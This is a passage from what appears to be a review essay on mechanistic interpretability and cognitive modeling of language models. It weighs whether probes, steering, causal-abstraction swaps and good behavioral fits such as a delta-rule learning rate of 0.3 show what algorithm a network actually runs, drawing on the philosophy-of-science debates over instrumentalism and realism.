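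The value neurons may partly be predicting how difficult the question is. They predicted success with an average score of 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while question length scored 0.62. The prompts also contained no payouts to learn from. A neuron that tracks whether a solution is going well could be useful for many purposes, so its existence doesn't show that the network uses prediction errors to correct stored values.

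### Values that the model does not act on

A network can also represent values accurately and still choose badly. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three open models navigate 5 × 5 grids while seeing only the neighboring squares. The prompt listed everything the model had seen so far. The researchers scored each possible move by the length of the shortest remaining route, assuming unseen squares were passable, and trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activity before it answered.

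The probe almost always identified the best move, even though the models often chose another. The figures for maps solved in this table come from a later test, in which the researchers used the probe to steer the models.

| Model | Model wrong but probe right | Maps solved without steering | Maps solved with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% of positions | 14 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% of positions | 58 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
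| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% of positions | 59 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

The model was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8 percent of positions. In a simulated online shop, the probe was right and the model wrong in about 40 percent of product comparisons.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent values without reliably using them. But the probe might be combining information about walls and the goal into a value that the model never computes. It learned from 1,200 maps with correct answers, and the researchers could also decode the map itself from the same model activity. They compared the probe with a rule that uses straight-line grid distance and ignores walls, and the probe did better where the model needed a detour. A fairer comparison would be a probe that received the map, position and goal directly. If it did equally well, the good decoding from the model's activity would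 be little evidence that the model represents values.

The researchers then tried to change the models' choices by moving the activity along the probe's direction. Moving it by the amount that should produce a given change in value had little effect in any layer. The models may still use values, because the best direction for reading a quantity can differ from the direction in which the activity moves when that quantity changes.

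Suppose one neuron carries the value plus an irrelevant signal, such as the length of the prompt, and another carries only the irrelevant signal. The probe recovers the value by subtracting the second neuron from the first. When the value itself rises by 1, the first neuron rises by 1 and the second stays the same. Steering along the probe's direction can raise the probe's output by the same amount, but it does so by raising the first neuron by 0.5 and lowering the second by 0.5. A later layer that uses only the first neuron therefore receives half the change.

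Luo and colleagues therefore measured how activity changes when values change. In the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked, and fitted a linear map B from the change in decoded values, Δv, to the change in activity:

Δh ≈ BΔv

Steering with this map shifted the models toward the better move more consistently, especially in later layers. Random directions of the same size and scrambled versions of the map did not have this consistent effect. When the researchers steered throughout whole games, all three models solved more grids and earned higher scores in the shop. The grid controller also replaced moves into known walls with the best-scored valid move, which may account for some of the gain there unless the unsteered games had the same correction.

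These interventions are better evidence of a causal role than decoding alone. But blocking a square changes the model's information about the map as well as the values of the moves, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs may not isolate value. Steering might work by making the model act as though a wall blocked one direction, which could change its choice without the model comparing values.

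## Tracing the full computation in small transformers

A single value signal explains only a small part of how a language model chooses. In a very small transformer, researchers can try to trace every step from the record of past events to the choice. Fang and Rajan did this with three-layer transformers and concluded that the models neither learned values nor planned in the usual sense.

### Shortcuts that look like planning

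The researchers used decision pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the best action from a record of exploration. One network learned to find a reward in 5 × 5 grids, and another in tree-shaped mazes where each fork has a left and a right branch. The full maze has seven levels and 127 positions, with the reward at one of its 64 dead ends.

Every grid had the same layout, but the reward's location and each square's random code of ten numbers changed from grid to grid, so the network had to work out from the record which code belonged to which square. The record had one token per move, which gave the explorer's position, its action, its next position and whether it found the reward. A final query token gave the network's current position, and the network chose its move there.

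In new grids, the network did almost as well as possible once the record included a single visit to the reward. A Q-learning agent trained on the same records did much worse, even though it didn't have to learn to tell the squares apart. When the record showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took the shortest route in over 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent expected by chance. These shorter routes often went through squares the explorer had never visited.

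Someone who saw only these choices might well conclude that the network plans, because a standard Q-learner has no useful values for unvisited squares and could find such a shortcut only by luck.

### Looking for values and plans

To test for model-free learning, Fang and Rajan trained linear decoders to read the value of the current position from the activity at the query token. They defined value as

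V = γ^d

where d is the number of moves to the reward. In the grid the decoders worked well, with an error as low as 0.04 for γ = 0.8. But they worked even better when d was the straight-line distance, which is the wrong measure for a player that can't move diagonally. For example, a square four steps to the side of the reward and a square two across and two up are both four moves away, so both have a value of 0.41. With straight-line distance, the second square would get 0.53. The decoders had probably picked up where the squares were, not what they were worth.

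In the maze, the decoders could recover value only within two or three steps of the reward, although a player at the entrance has to make six correct moves. They did best with a discount factor of γ = 0.4, which makes the value at the entrance only 0.004, too small to guide a player much.

These results count against a standard value learner, but they come from decoding alone. Also, the researchers decoded the value of a position, while a Q-learner compares the values of actions. For a Q-learner, the value of a position is the largest of its action values, which is not a linear function of them, so a linear decoder could miss it.

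A planner has to use the moves that lie between its position and the reward. Fang and Rajan first estimated how much each token in the record contributed to the choice. Tokens near the current position or the reward contributed a lot, and those in between contributed little. The researchers then stopped the query token from attending to any token that involved a given position. Blocking positions along the route hardly affected the choice in either task.

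This intervention is better evidence than the decoding, but it has two limits. The researchers blocked attention in one layer at a time, so the network might have obtained the same information in another layer. They also blocked attention only for the query token. The tokens in the record exchange information before the network reaches the query, and the test can't rule out a route worked out at that stage. The results therefore count against planning at the moment of choice but leave open whether the network plans in advance.

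### The algorithms they propose

For the grid, Fang and Rajan propose that the network joins neighboring moves into a map, computes the angle from the current square to the reward, and moves in that direction. If the reward is three squares to the right and one up, the angle is about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the network would move right. This would explain the shortcuts, since the network wouldn't need to have seen the squares in between.

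The maze needs a different method. Left or right is the best move at only six of the 127 positions, all on the path from the entrance to the reward. Nearly everywhere else, the best move is back toward the entrance. The researchers propose that the network works backward from the reward and tags the recorded moves on the path to it. At the query, it searches for tagged moves that involve its current position. If it finds one, it uses that move to choose left or right. Otherwise, it goes back.

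The evidence for the individual steps varies:

| Task | Proposed step | Main evidence | Tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Join moves into a map | Decoders can read positions, and attention spreads from nearby squares to distant ones | No |
| Grid | Compute the angle to the reward in layer 2 | Decoders can read the angle, and blocking layer 2's attention near the current square or the reward harms the choice | Partly |
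| Grid | Move in that direction | The network's choices fit the angle | No |
| Maze | Tag moves on the path | Decoders can tell which recorded moves lie on the path | No |
| Maze | Look up the current position in the last layer | The choice survives when the last layer can attend only to moves involving that position | Yes |
| Maze | Follow a tagged move, or go back by default | Path moves are enough for a correct choice and other moves are not; without reward information, the network goes back | Partly |

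No one has changed the angle inside the grid network to test whether the network then moves in the new direction. The tags in the maze are also inferred. The last layer needs information from the moves on the path, but that might not be the signal the decoders found.

The maze proposal makes a testable prediction. Each token can use only earlier tokens, so a move made before the explorer first found the reward can't have a tag. If the record stopped at that first discovery, only the final move into the reward could have one. The tags should then give the network the correct turn at only one of the six positions on the path. If it chose correctly at the others, it would also have to be using another method.

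Fang and Rajan classify the strategy as neither planning nor Q-learning, though some people might still call the tagging a form of planning done before the question arrives, and it also resembles Q-learning, which spreads information backward from rewards. They contrast their conclusion with earlier studies, including one by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, that inferred planning from the behavior of similarly trained networks. Those studies used different networks and tasks, so the new result doesn't refute them, and Fang and Rajan accept that training might produce ordinary planning elsewhere. But their result shows that flexible behavior can come from a procedure that a comparison of Q-learners and planners would leave out.

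### Matching changes in the network to changes in the algorithm

Blocking attention shows whether a network needs certain information. To test a claim about its algorithm, researchers can swap activity between runs. The theory behind such swaps is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use to unify many methods for studying networks from the inside. It requires that

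τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. τ translates the network's activity into values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and then translating its activity must give the same result as making the matching change to the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a task in which a player sees two pairs of objects and says whether they show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. Replacing the second result with one from a matching pair should change the answer to yes. A trained network gave the expected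 answers after swaps like this, but only when researchers first rotated its activity, because no separate groups of neurons corresponded to the two checks.

Whether a system counts as implementing an algorithm can depend heavily on the translation we choose. Another player might check the first pair and compute the final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the second pair separately. We can still infer whether the second pair matches from the first check and the answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. A translation can treat the first check and the answer together as the variable "second pair matches", and we can change that variable by adjusting the answer to suit the first check. The player then passes as an implementation of the first algorithm, although many people would deny that it uses that algorithm.

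The match is rarely exact in large networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the aim there as approximate causal abstraction, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an all-or-nothing definition makes partial explanations hard to assess. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match may not show where the network represents each variable.

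### Several explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. Both algorithms passed every swap test, with 159 perfect translations in total.

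Many of these explanations locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so the totals overstate the uncertainty about the algorithm. The success of both candidates is more troubling, because a researcher who had tested only one would have taken its perfect score as confirmation. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks.

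Different circuits can implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits found with common tokens differed from those found with rare ones. Yet connections found in one condition also helped in the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The differences between these circuits seem to come from the search method, which has to select among interchangeable connections.

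A group of neurons can also affect a model's answers without carrying the information a researcher expects. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 selected neurons to zero while a small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the correct answer fell by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. But giving the selected neurons their activity from other questions also barely changed it, so they apparently carried no information about the particular question.

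Sparse autoencoders don't remove the ambiguity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that researchers can break a network's activity into features in more than one way.

### What counts as a real match

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm. The problem also appears in the paper's experiments with Pythia models on sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where the model has to name the other person in the story. With a flexible translation, the swaps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

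The translation did poorly on sentences with names it hadn't been trained on. This suggests that testing a translation on new cases can help separate real matches from empty ones, an idea central to Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply. They accept that nearly every network implements every algorithm if the translation has no limits, but they argue that a good explanation should also predict behavior in new situations. For example, if a child uses the first algorithm above to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the child should be able to compare arrows the same way once they can tell up from down.

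The grid network can be tested in a similar way. If it simply heads toward the reward, a wall across the direct route should stop it, even when the record shows a way around. If it took the detour, the proposed algorithm would be wrong or incomplete. The result would be informative whichever translation researchers had used to find the angle.

Even linear translations can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how, using a rule that gives "man" a singular verb and "woman" a plural one, which no competent English speaker follows. Suppose neuron G is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but has no outgoing connections. Neuron N is −0.5 for both words, and it makes the verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive.

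A translation might treat G + N as one variable, which is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". Copying the value for "woman" into the sentence about a man raises the sum by 2, and a swap along the G + N direction does this by adding 1 to each neuron. N rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so the verb becomes plural. The model now seems to choose verbs by gender, although G can't affect anything.

Sutter and colleagues found a false match of this kind for the gender rule in Pythia-1B. They found another in Llama 3.1 8B for carrying the 1 in addition, which a benchmark had treated as a plausible real feature. Swaps changed the tens digit as carrying would, but removing the two directions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The researchers caution that networks can compensate for missing parts. Their translations were also slightly more flexible than the usual rotations, which matched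 these rules less well.

Researchers disagree about when such a match is a problem. In an earlier exchange, Makelov and colleagues criticized swaps that change the output through activity that normally doesn't affect it. Wu and colleagues replied that these swaps aren't necessarily unfaithful, and that the resulting explanations still help people predict and control the network. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but it could still be wrong about whether the model corrects a stored value or rereads the payouts.

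### From three layers to a large language model

The particular algorithms that Fang and Rajan propose probably won't carry over to large language models. Each of their networks learned one kind of task and could exploit its regularities, such as the fixed shape of the grid. A language model learns from many kinds of text, spreads each event over several tokens and may reason in writing before it chooses. Fang and Rajan traced the algorithm only in the best of five training runs for each task, although a six-layer maze network also relied mostly on tokens near its position and the reward.

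Their finding about where the computation happens is more likely to be useful. Both networks seem to do much of it at the tokens of the record, before they reach the query. A language model playing slot machines could similarly combine payouts at the tokens that list them. A researcher who looked only at the last token might find a finished estimate and assume that the model had been correcting a stored value. The researcher would also have to examine the earlier tokens to find out how the model built that estimate.

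Nobody can search a large language model exhaustively for rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks may not be representative, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. Their result for several tasks is mildly encouraging, since language models use one network for a huge number of tasks. But it comes from networks with three units per hidden layer, and the work on Pythia shows that researchers can find several circuits for one behavior even in models with over a billion parameters.

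## Arguments over what a good fit entitles us to believe

For large language models, researchers usually have a good behavioral fit and, at best, partial evidence from inside the network. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for decades about what we can conclude from such evidence, because they also have models that predict well and systems they can't fully inspect.

### Models as tools for prediction

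Milton Friedman gave the best-known defense of as-if models in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. His example was expert billiards players, whose shots could be predicted well by assuming they work out the angles with complicated formulas, even though nobody thinks they do. By this standard, a researcher who only wants to predict a language model's next pick needn't care whether the model stores a value.

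Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), take a similar attitude toward Bayesian models of perception, at least for now. Their main example is an experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, in which people judged which of two ridges was taller by touch, by sight or by both. If touch has variance T and sight has variance S, the best way to combine them gives sight a weight of T/(T + S), and the combined estimate has a variance of

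TS/(T + S)

Suppose the variance is 4 for touch alone and 1 for sight alone. Sight should get a weight of 0.8, and the combined variance should be 0.8, lower than for either sense alone. If the experimenter blurs the view until the variance for sight is also 4, each sense should get half the weight, and the combined variance should be 2. Ernst and Banks measured the variance for each sense separately and used the results to predict judgments that involved both. The predictions were very close.

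Results like this don't show that the brain must represent probability distributions and combine them by Bayes' rule, though some neuroscientists concluded that they do. Colombo and Seriès point out that a person could learn, through trial and error, a table of which judgment to make for each combination of sensations, and do equally well without computing any probabilities. Modelers also tend to choose priors and error penalties for mathematical convenience, and they rarely measure either in people.

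Realists reply with the "no-miracles" argument, which holds that a model's success would be a miracle if nothing in the system corresponded to it. But if a network computes nearly the same function from histories to picks as the delta rule, the delta rule will predict its picks whatever steps the network takes. Recency-weighted rereading computes nearly that function, so the delta rule's success can be explained without assuming that the network runs it.

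An instrumentalist, who treats the delta rule only as a predictive tool, has no reason to expect it to predict the effects of a change inside the network, because those effects depend on the steps the network actually runs.

### Matching the parts of a model to the parts of a network

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. For the delta rule, activity in the network would have to carry each machine's value and the prediction error. The causal links would also have to match, so with a learning rate of 0.3, raising the error by 1 should raise the next value by 0.3.

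Colombo and Seriès mention two modelers who applied a similar standard to themselves. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fiber, but they warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favor of the mechanism" they had in mind. In the equations, the potassium current depends on the fourth power of one variable, and biologists later found that potassium channels have four subunits. The fourth power was a clue to the channels' structure, but confirming it took work on the channels themselves.

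Critics of the mapping requirement reply that a model can explain something by showing what would have happened if things had been different. A fitted delta rule can do this to some extent. We can use it to predict what a language model would probably have picked if the last payout had been a loss, but not what the language model would have picked if a researcher had changed its activity in layer 34. Whether the fit counts as an explanation therefore depends partly on which of these questions we want to answer.

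### Why a player might use a rate of 0.3

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think a computational-level account can explain something in its own right. Bechtel and Shagrir illustrate this with the part of the brain that controls eye position. It converts signals for the eye's velocity into signals for its position, which amounts to mathematical integration. Knowing how the neurons do this would not explain why they integrate rather than, say, multiply. They integrate because the eye's change in position is the integral of its velocity, so they need to compute the same relation to move the eye to the right place.

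A learning rate can have this kind of explanation too. Rearranging the formula for the Kalman filter's settled learning rate k gives the ratio of drift variance v to noise variance σ² that it suits:

v/σ² = k²/(1 − k)

A rate of 0.3 is therefore best when the drift variance is about 13 percent of the noise variance. If the machines in the game have that ratio, we can explain why a successful player would use a rate of 0.3 even if we don't know how it chooses. We can also predict that the rate should rise to about 0.5 if the drift variance quadruples.

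Under the formula, any rate between 0 and 1 is ideal for some ratio of drift variance to noise variance. Even a rate of 0.86 is ideal if the drift variance is 5.3 times the noise variance. A researcher who can choose the environment after seeing the rate can therefore always describe the player as rational.

Matt Jones and Bradley Love made this kind of complaint about Bayesian cognitive science in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). Love summarizes their case in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (2015). When a rational account fails, its supporters can revise their assumptions about the environment or the person's goal until it fits. They also ignore evidence that could limit their choices, such as response times, brain imaging and child development. They appeal to natural selection but usually leave out the time and energy a mechanism needs.

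Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that the criticism would be justified if anyone held the position it describes, but nobody does. They say that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms and neural circuits, pay close attention to the environment and compare rival models rigorously. They also argue for studying the function first, since we are more likely to work out a pocket calculator's algorithm once we know that it adds. Bechtel and Shagrir agree, but ask how we would find out that it adds. Marr proposed looking for clues in the environment, which they think are harder to find than he expected. They also point out that Marr wanted to identify the function a system actually computes, while Bayesian models describe the function it should compute and assume that the system comes close.

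The reply is a good defense of careful Bayesian work, but it doesn't support an explanation that relies on an environment nobody has measured. Researchers can easily avoid this problem in a slot-machine experiment because they program the payouts. In the casinos where Claude played, the odds never changed, so no constant learning rate was ideal. Anyone calling Claude's rates rational would have to appeal to something else, such as the environments described in its training text, and would need independent evidence of what those were like.

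A rate also isn't more credible just because it was derived from Bayesian principles. In *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann argue that the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than its alternatives.

### From good solutions to likely algorithms

Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman proposed a way to get from the computational level to the algorithmic level in 2015. They ask which algorithm would do best once we subtract the cost of running it:

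best algorithm = the one with the highest (expected reward − cost of computation)

Carlos Zednik and Frank Jäkel (2016) describe a looser version of this practice, in which researchers start from the Bayesian solution and use rules of thumb to find algorithms worth testing. They consider this strategy productive but not reliable.

Which algorithm makes sense for a system depends on which operations are hard for it. People find it hard to remember a long list of payouts, so it makes sense for them to keep one value per machine and correct it. For a transformer, one attention step over the listed payouts takes less computation than many layers of successive corrections, so the same reasoning favors rereading. This is a reason to take rereading seriously before looking at the data, but it isn't evidence that a particular language model rereads. The comparison also changes if the model can write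 down its running estimates. Ku and colleagues suggest using a related approach to work out how many tokens of reasoning a model should write before it answers.

Love doubts that this strategy will work well for people. Their choices depart from the ideal for many reasons besides limited capacity, and in some tasks more thinking makes them do worse. Differences between young and old people, or between healthy people and patients, are also unlikely to be explained mainly by how closely each group approximates the same ideal solution.

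Love prefers to start with a model of the algorithm and test it against behavior and the brain. In one study, Love and colleagues fitted a model of category learning to the behavior of people learning a rule with exceptions. They then computed the model's recognition strength for each item and the size of its correction after feedback. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, correlated with both. Demircan and colleagues used the same method on Llama, and the same caution about correlations applies. Love also reports that the model later predicted how aging affects learning, which is better evidence because the researchers had not built it to match those results.

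### Patterns that shorten the record

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a milder form of realism. On this view, a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item, even if the description must include some exceptions. Dennett used this idea to defend the reality of beliefs. Attributing beliefs to people makes their behavior far easier to predict, whether or not each belief is a separate item in the brain.

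We can apply this test to the delta rule. Listing 100 picks between two machines takes 100 bits. In the earlier example, the delta rule had a BIC of 109.2 on those picks. Half the BIC is roughly the length of the description in nats, including the parameters, and dividing by ln 2 converts this to 79 bits. The rule saves 21 bits, so it captures a real pattern in Dennett's sense. The richer rule, which added a habit of repeating picks, needed about 83 bits, so it also captures a real pattern, though less efficiently. Dennett accepted that the same data can contain more than one real pattern.

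Recency-weighted rereading gives the same 79 bits as the delta rule because it assigns the same probabilities. Dennett's test therefore supports realism about how past payouts influence the picks, but not about a stored value.

The test can also show that a fit is misleading. For example, a delta rule with α = 0.1 and β = 20 shortens the record of a player that always picks left, but the description "always left" shortens it more.

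### When a good fit supports a claim about the algorithm

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) set out an argument that researchers often make when they use neural networks as models of people: if the model correlates with human behavior or brain activity, then it does what people do; it does correlate, so it does what people do.

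The argument is logically valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone really believes the first premise. Anyone who did would also have to conclude that a model that doesn't do what people do can't correlate with their behavior. Researchers don't reason this way. When some image-recognition networks mistake a slightly altered picture of a panda for a gibbon, which no person would do, researchers try to make the networks more humanlike and continue to treat the correlations as evidence that the networks resemble people.

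The reverse premise, that the delta rule will fit a network's picks if the network runs it, is more believable. But this premise and a good fit don't imply that the network runs the delta rule. Logicians call the mistake of inferring that it does affirming the consequent. A bad fit would count against the whole fitted model, of which the delta rule is only one part. If a network used the delta rule and also favored the first machine listed, a delta-rule model without that preference could fit badly.

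Scientists can rarely prove their conclusions by deduction, and Guest and Martin don't recommend that they try. Bayes' rule shows how much a fit can support the delta rule, D, over a rival, R:

P(D | picks)/P(R | picks) = [P(D)/P(R)] × [P(picks | D)/P(picks | R)]

The last ratio is 1 if R is recency-weighted rereading, so the fit doesn't change the odds. If R is a Bayesian counter, about six picks after the right histories can multiply the odds by 10. A good fit therefore supports a claim about the algorithm when the comparison includes the serious rivals and they would probably have failed where the chosen model succeeded.

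A successful prediction supports a model more if it could easily have been wrong. Ernst and Banks's prediction could have failed because they fitted no parameters to the judgments that involved both senses. Colombo and Seriès contrast this with Bayesian models of perceived speed, which critics said modelers could match to almost any result by changing the shape of the prior. Colombo and Seriès also distinguish several ways a prediction can be new: researchers may not have known the result, they may not have built the model to match it, or no existing rival may predict it. The last kind is the most useful for identifying an algorithm.

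Another good test is whether a player can transfer what it has learned to a new task. Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed this for perception, and it would be easy to adapt for slot machines. Suppose a machine's color indicates how fast its average payout drifts, and the type of display indicates how noisy the payouts are. The player practices on two combinations and then meets a new one:

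| Machine | Drift variance | Noise variance | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice: slow, clear display | 1 | 6 | 1/3 |
| Practice: fast, noisy display | 8 | 16 | 1/2 |
| Test: fast, clear display | 8 | 6 | 2/3 |

A player that had only learned a suitable rate for each practice machine would have no reason to use 2/3 on the new one, but one that had learned about drift and noise separately could combine them and use roughly the right rate with little further practice. If a language model reached roughly the right rate that quickly, this would be good evidence that the model uses separate information about drift and noise, though not that it corrects a stored value.

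A failure to transfer priors would be harder to interpret. Colombo and Seriès note that people's priors may be specific to one task, so even a Bayesian player could fail to transfer them to another task.

### The debate over language models

Ku and colleagues are optimistic about using behavior to study how language models work, including at the algorithmic level. One of their examples concerns vision-language models, which take images as well as text. These models easily find an object that stands out by a single feature, but they get worse at finding one defined by a combination of features as the number of other objects grows. They also mix up features, such as reporting a red circle when shown a red square and a blue circle, and do so more often when there are more chances for confusion. People make similar mistakes when they have to take in many objects at once.

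Ku and colleagues infer that the models process the objects in parallel and represent them with shared features. This inference is much stronger than one based on a good fit alone, because the hypothesis predicts a particular pattern of mistakes that a system handling one object at a time should largely avoid, and because we already know that transformers do a lot of their processing in parallel.

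Ku and colleagues also think a Bayesian model can be useful when a language model only roughly follows it, because the departures show researchers what they still have to explain at the other levels.

*Not Even Wrong* is more skeptical about prediction. It argues that if Centaur had predicted people's choices no better than chance, no theory of cognition would have been refuted, because the fault could have been in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the transformer architecture or any of the 70 billion parameters. Established theories of cognition do rule out some results, such as memories of events becoming easier to recall simply because time passes. Centaur could probably learn to predict that pattern as easily as the real one.

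The delta rule does better by this standard. If β is positive, a payout above a machine's current value can never make the player less likely to pick that machine next. A language model that regularly became less likely to pick a machine after such a payout would refute the rule. Small models fitted to language models are therefore less open to this objection than language models fitted to people. But they become more open to it as researchers add second learning rates, forgetting and habits, since each addition allows more patterns of choice.

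*Not Even Wrong* also borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's observation that two theories with the same predictions can still give scientists different ideas. This is a reason to keep both the delta rule and rereading in mind. The delta rule suggests looking for prediction errors in the network, while rereading suggests looking at how attention weights past payouts.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, ask when a language model that behaves like people can help explain human cognition. They conclude that a close fit to human behavior is necessary for this but not sufficient. They call the assumption that connects a model's output to a measure of human behavior a linking hypothesis. A close fit under one linking hypothesis can disappear under another, so they recommend trying several.

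The same advice applies to a learning rate of 0.3, which researchers could estimate from sampled picks, token probabilities or values the language model writes down. If all three gave about 0.3, the estimate would be less likely to depend on the method.

Shah and colleagues also say that success with a single model shows at most that an explanation is possible. To find out which features of a model matter, they recommend comparing models with different architectures or training, or removing parts of one model. Behavioral fits can help in such experiments. Suppose a researcher stops the last token from attending to older payouts and then fits the learning rate again. If the network had been computing its choice from the whole record at the last token, it should now rely more on recent payouts, and the fitted rate should rise. If earlier tokens had already combined the payouts into an estimate,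 the rate could stay at 0.3.

### What a researcher could write about 0.3

The different positions allow different claims about the same fitted rate, and most of them ask for something more than the fit:

| Position | What the researcher could write | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalism | "A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 predicts the picks in this game." | Good predictions of picks not used in the fit |
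| Dennett's realism | "A payout's influence really does shrink by about 30 percent with every later play." | A shorter description of the picks than other patterns allow |
| Computational-level explanation | "The model gives the latest payout 30 percent of the weight because that suits how the payouts drift." | Independent measurements of drift and noise, and a rate that changes with them |
| Resource-based explanation | "Rereading the record with these weights would be an efficient way for a transformer to play." | A realistic account of what each algorithm costs, then a test of whether the model uses it |
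| Mechanism | "The model stores a value and corrects it by 30 percent of the prediction error." | Matching activity inside the network, and interventions with the predicted effects |

A researcher could accept several of these claims at once, because they answer different questions. Problems arise when a researcher has evidence for one claim but states another. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, distinguish black-box modeling, which relates a system's inputs to its outputs, from mechanistic modeling, which makes claims about the processes in between. Schubert and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues both did black-box modeling, but they sometimes described their results in the language of the last row when their evidence supported only the claims in the first two.
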